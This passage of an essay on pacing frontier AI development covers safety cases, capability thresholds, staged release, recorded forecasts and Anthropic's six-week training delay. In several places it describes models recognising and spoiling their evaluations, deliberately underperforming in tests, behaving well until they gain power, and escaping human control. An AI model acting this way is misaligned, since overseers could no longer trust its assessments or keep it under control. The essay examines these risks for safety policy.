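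Real systems are also safer in some uses than in others, and the public may bear most of a loss that the company leaves out of its calculations. The value of holding a model back also varies, since the company could learn more while it waits or lose customers to a rival. A company may still use an unreleased model internally, where it could also do harm.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a version in which an AI company has to argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before it can deploy the model. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to stop development until it has answered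 their objections.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has much of this structure. One of its eight main claims is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which Anthropic has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support this:

1. Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
2. Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
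3. The training that Anthropic actually used is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
4. Anthropic's own assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they can fail separately. Suppose two checks each miss a fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If they always miss it for the same reason, both miss it 20% of the time. Evaluation awareness could cause this kind of shared failure. A model that recognises tests can spoil its own assessment, and earlier models that did the same can make past experience look better than it was. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

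A safety case requires more understanding than the other tools do. For a weak model, a company can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm and support this with tests of its abilities. Once a model could do serious harm, the company has to argue that the model won't misuse its abilities or that other safeguards will stop it. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks that nobody knows how to make a compelling case of that kind, even in theory. With so much pressure to continue, auditors would probably approve dangerous models, and the companies would carry on with that approval.

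Westover adds that even a perfect test of whether a deployment would do harm would not be enough, since thieves could steal a company's methods before it deployed anything. The ability to slow AI development should also be tested before danger is imminent. Westover prefers limits that don't depend on judging a particular model, such as a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, or a ban on using models less than six months old for that research.

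Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to a cap but prefers blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because this gives companies a reason to make their technology safer. That advantage depends on auditors being able to tell which models are safer. They can currently do so only partly, which is a good argument for using a simple cap until they improve.

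### Capability thresholds

A developer that sets a capability threshold decides in advance which precautions it will take once a model reaches a certain ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the best-known policy of this kind, sets thresholds for dangers that include the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons.

A developer can use capability thresholds without knowing how a model works, as long as it can measure what the model can do. It has to find a dangerous ability before users do, which is harder if the model deliberately performs badly in tests. It also has to test often enough that the model doesn't go from well below a threshold to well above it between tests. Since developers can't reliably forecast individual abilities, they need to set each threshold some way below the dangerous level.

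A threshold is also useful only if the developer keeps its promises when a model reaches it. Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put the required precautions in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic turned some demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, but it did not weaken any precautions already in use.

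The person who led the drafting defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, but that readers had got the impression it had bound itself to pause. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it makes voluntary thresholds look weaker. A company is most likely to reach a dangerous threshold when competition is fierce, which is also when it has the strongest reason to change the rule.

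### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users, watches what happens, and then gives it to more. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently done something similar with its own staff, limiting their use of a new frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

A trial can be worthwhile even when full release is not. In the release example, suppose a trial yields 7 if the system is safe and −10 if it is not. At the starting risk of 10%, the trial is worth 5.3 on average, slightly more than holding back, and the company also learns from it.

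A staged release requires almost no understanding of the model, but it works only if the early failures are small, visible and reversible. A small trial will probably miss rare faults. If a fault appears at random in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing it. A model that behaved well until it had more power would pass a trial of any size. Staged release also fails if the developer publishes the weights, because the developer can't take them back.

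### Predictions recorded before training

A developer can find out how well it understands its models by writing down what it expects before it trains one. It might give a 90% probability that the new model will cheat on fewer than 5% of a fixed set of programming tasks. Afterwards it scores each forecast with

(probability given − result)²

where the result is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it did not. A correct forecast at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so lower is better. Someone who knows nothing can always say 50% and score 0.25. A developer whose average is worse than that would have done better to admit that it didn't know.

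A developer can record forecasts without understanding its model, but someone has to think of which behaviours to forecast. Before emergent misalignment was discovered, nobody would have listed praise for Nazis as a possible result of training on insecure code. The developer could partly deal with this by also forecasting surprises, for instance by giving a 70% probability that testers will find no serious misbehaviour outside its list. If surprises keep turning up more often than it expected, it should put tighter limits on its next model.

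Anthropic already records some forecasts about its own safety work. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027, and finished in October. Forecasts of how a model will behave would be harder to make and more informative. Hubinger wants researchers to become very good at making them, because developers may one day have to train a model whose behaviour they can't reliably check afterwards.

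### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in the second of his pacing essays that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. In the passage, which *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) quotes in full, he said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress was insufficient by January.

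*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the law. The AI Futures Project used its own model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate what each measure would achieve. The waiting periods in the table apply to every new model from now on.

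| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI automates all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months until AI automates all AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay achieves so little on this estimate because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low and stresses that the figures for the longer waits are very uncertain. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence, and got 37 days for the shorter wait and 126 for a 60-day one.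 In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought Dario Amodei's offer to slow AI development was absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argued that the driver ought to stop, whereas Amodei's proposal was like slowing down to about 85.

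These critics are right that the measures will hardly postpone dangerous AI. But Anthropic mainly wanted the six-week delay so it could improve its security before it had a more valuable model to protect, and it gets the full six weeks for that. A commenter on Krym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Outside readers can't rule that out, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to.

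### The case against waiting

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying AI by even a year would lead to many deaths that it could have prevented.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that too much caution would do far less harm than too little, and that people could restart AI development after a stop. She compares worrying about too much caution to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. The release example has the same imbalance. Holding back a safe system loses 5 compared with releasing it, while releasing an unsafe one loses 105 compared with holding it back. Grace's reply is convincing for delays of months. Over a stop of many years, however, the lost benefits would add up, and her confidence that people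 would start again is only a guess about politics. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position.

Rivals may not wait. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe and release it at the last possible moment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this has the same result as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases people who think they are the good side build the dangerous system first.

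Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offers a more practical reply in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). A company could stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed, which would limit its losses. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and that companies are not used to doing this.

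A slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. But American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so the United States could not wait alone for several years without losing its lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take that long, so he wants an international agreement. His conclusion follows if the problem is as hard as the Apollo program, but the existing lead might be enough if it is only as hard as developing the steam engine.

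The last objection is that researchers need stronger models to study. Amodei thinks this was a good reason not to pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for such research.

Some dangers may still appear only in stronger models, and Hubinger and Leike say that researchers have not yet faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. Hubinger proposes building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it early. In 2025 he thought researchers could probably already study the dangers of training on long tasks this way. Researchers also have plenty left to explain in older models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, since circuit tracing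 did not work well on most prompts.
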